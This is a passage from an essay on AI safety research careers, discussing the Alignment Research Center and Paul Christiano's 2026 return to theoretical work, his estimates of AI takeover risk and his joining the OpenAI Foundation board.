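An organisation like this could also hire people from ARC. Resolution is interested in heuristic arguments, among other subjects, and gives its research directors substantial freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. A former ARC theorist who led such a team would pass all three tests for a descendant without having to raise money. No one from ARC is known to have done this.

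### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano had at least as many other options as Irving, and in 2026 he went back to ARC. He wrote that he was passing up many of those options because he thought the safety community undervalued this kind of research. He saw a 20–30% chance that existing methods would fail before AI became broadly superhuman. People might then have only months or years to find another approach during a crisis, so it would help to have done some of the thinking beforehand. He estimated that ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

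In the discussion that followed, he also gave one of the main arguments for working on something else. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case a new theory would help little, while a careful engineer at an AI company or a capable official might help a lot. Researchers who accept all of Christiano's estimates could still reasonably choose applied work if they are better at it.

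Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it acted well.

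Within a few months, the same sense of urgency led Christiano to join the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and to return to theory. Short timelines don't necessarily draw people away from theory, at least when they think it could still be useful. But Christiano was returning to an organisation he had founded, which already had a staff and a research programme. A junior theorist who left ARC for a government job and later wanted to return to the research would have to build an organisation from nothing or apply to ARC again.
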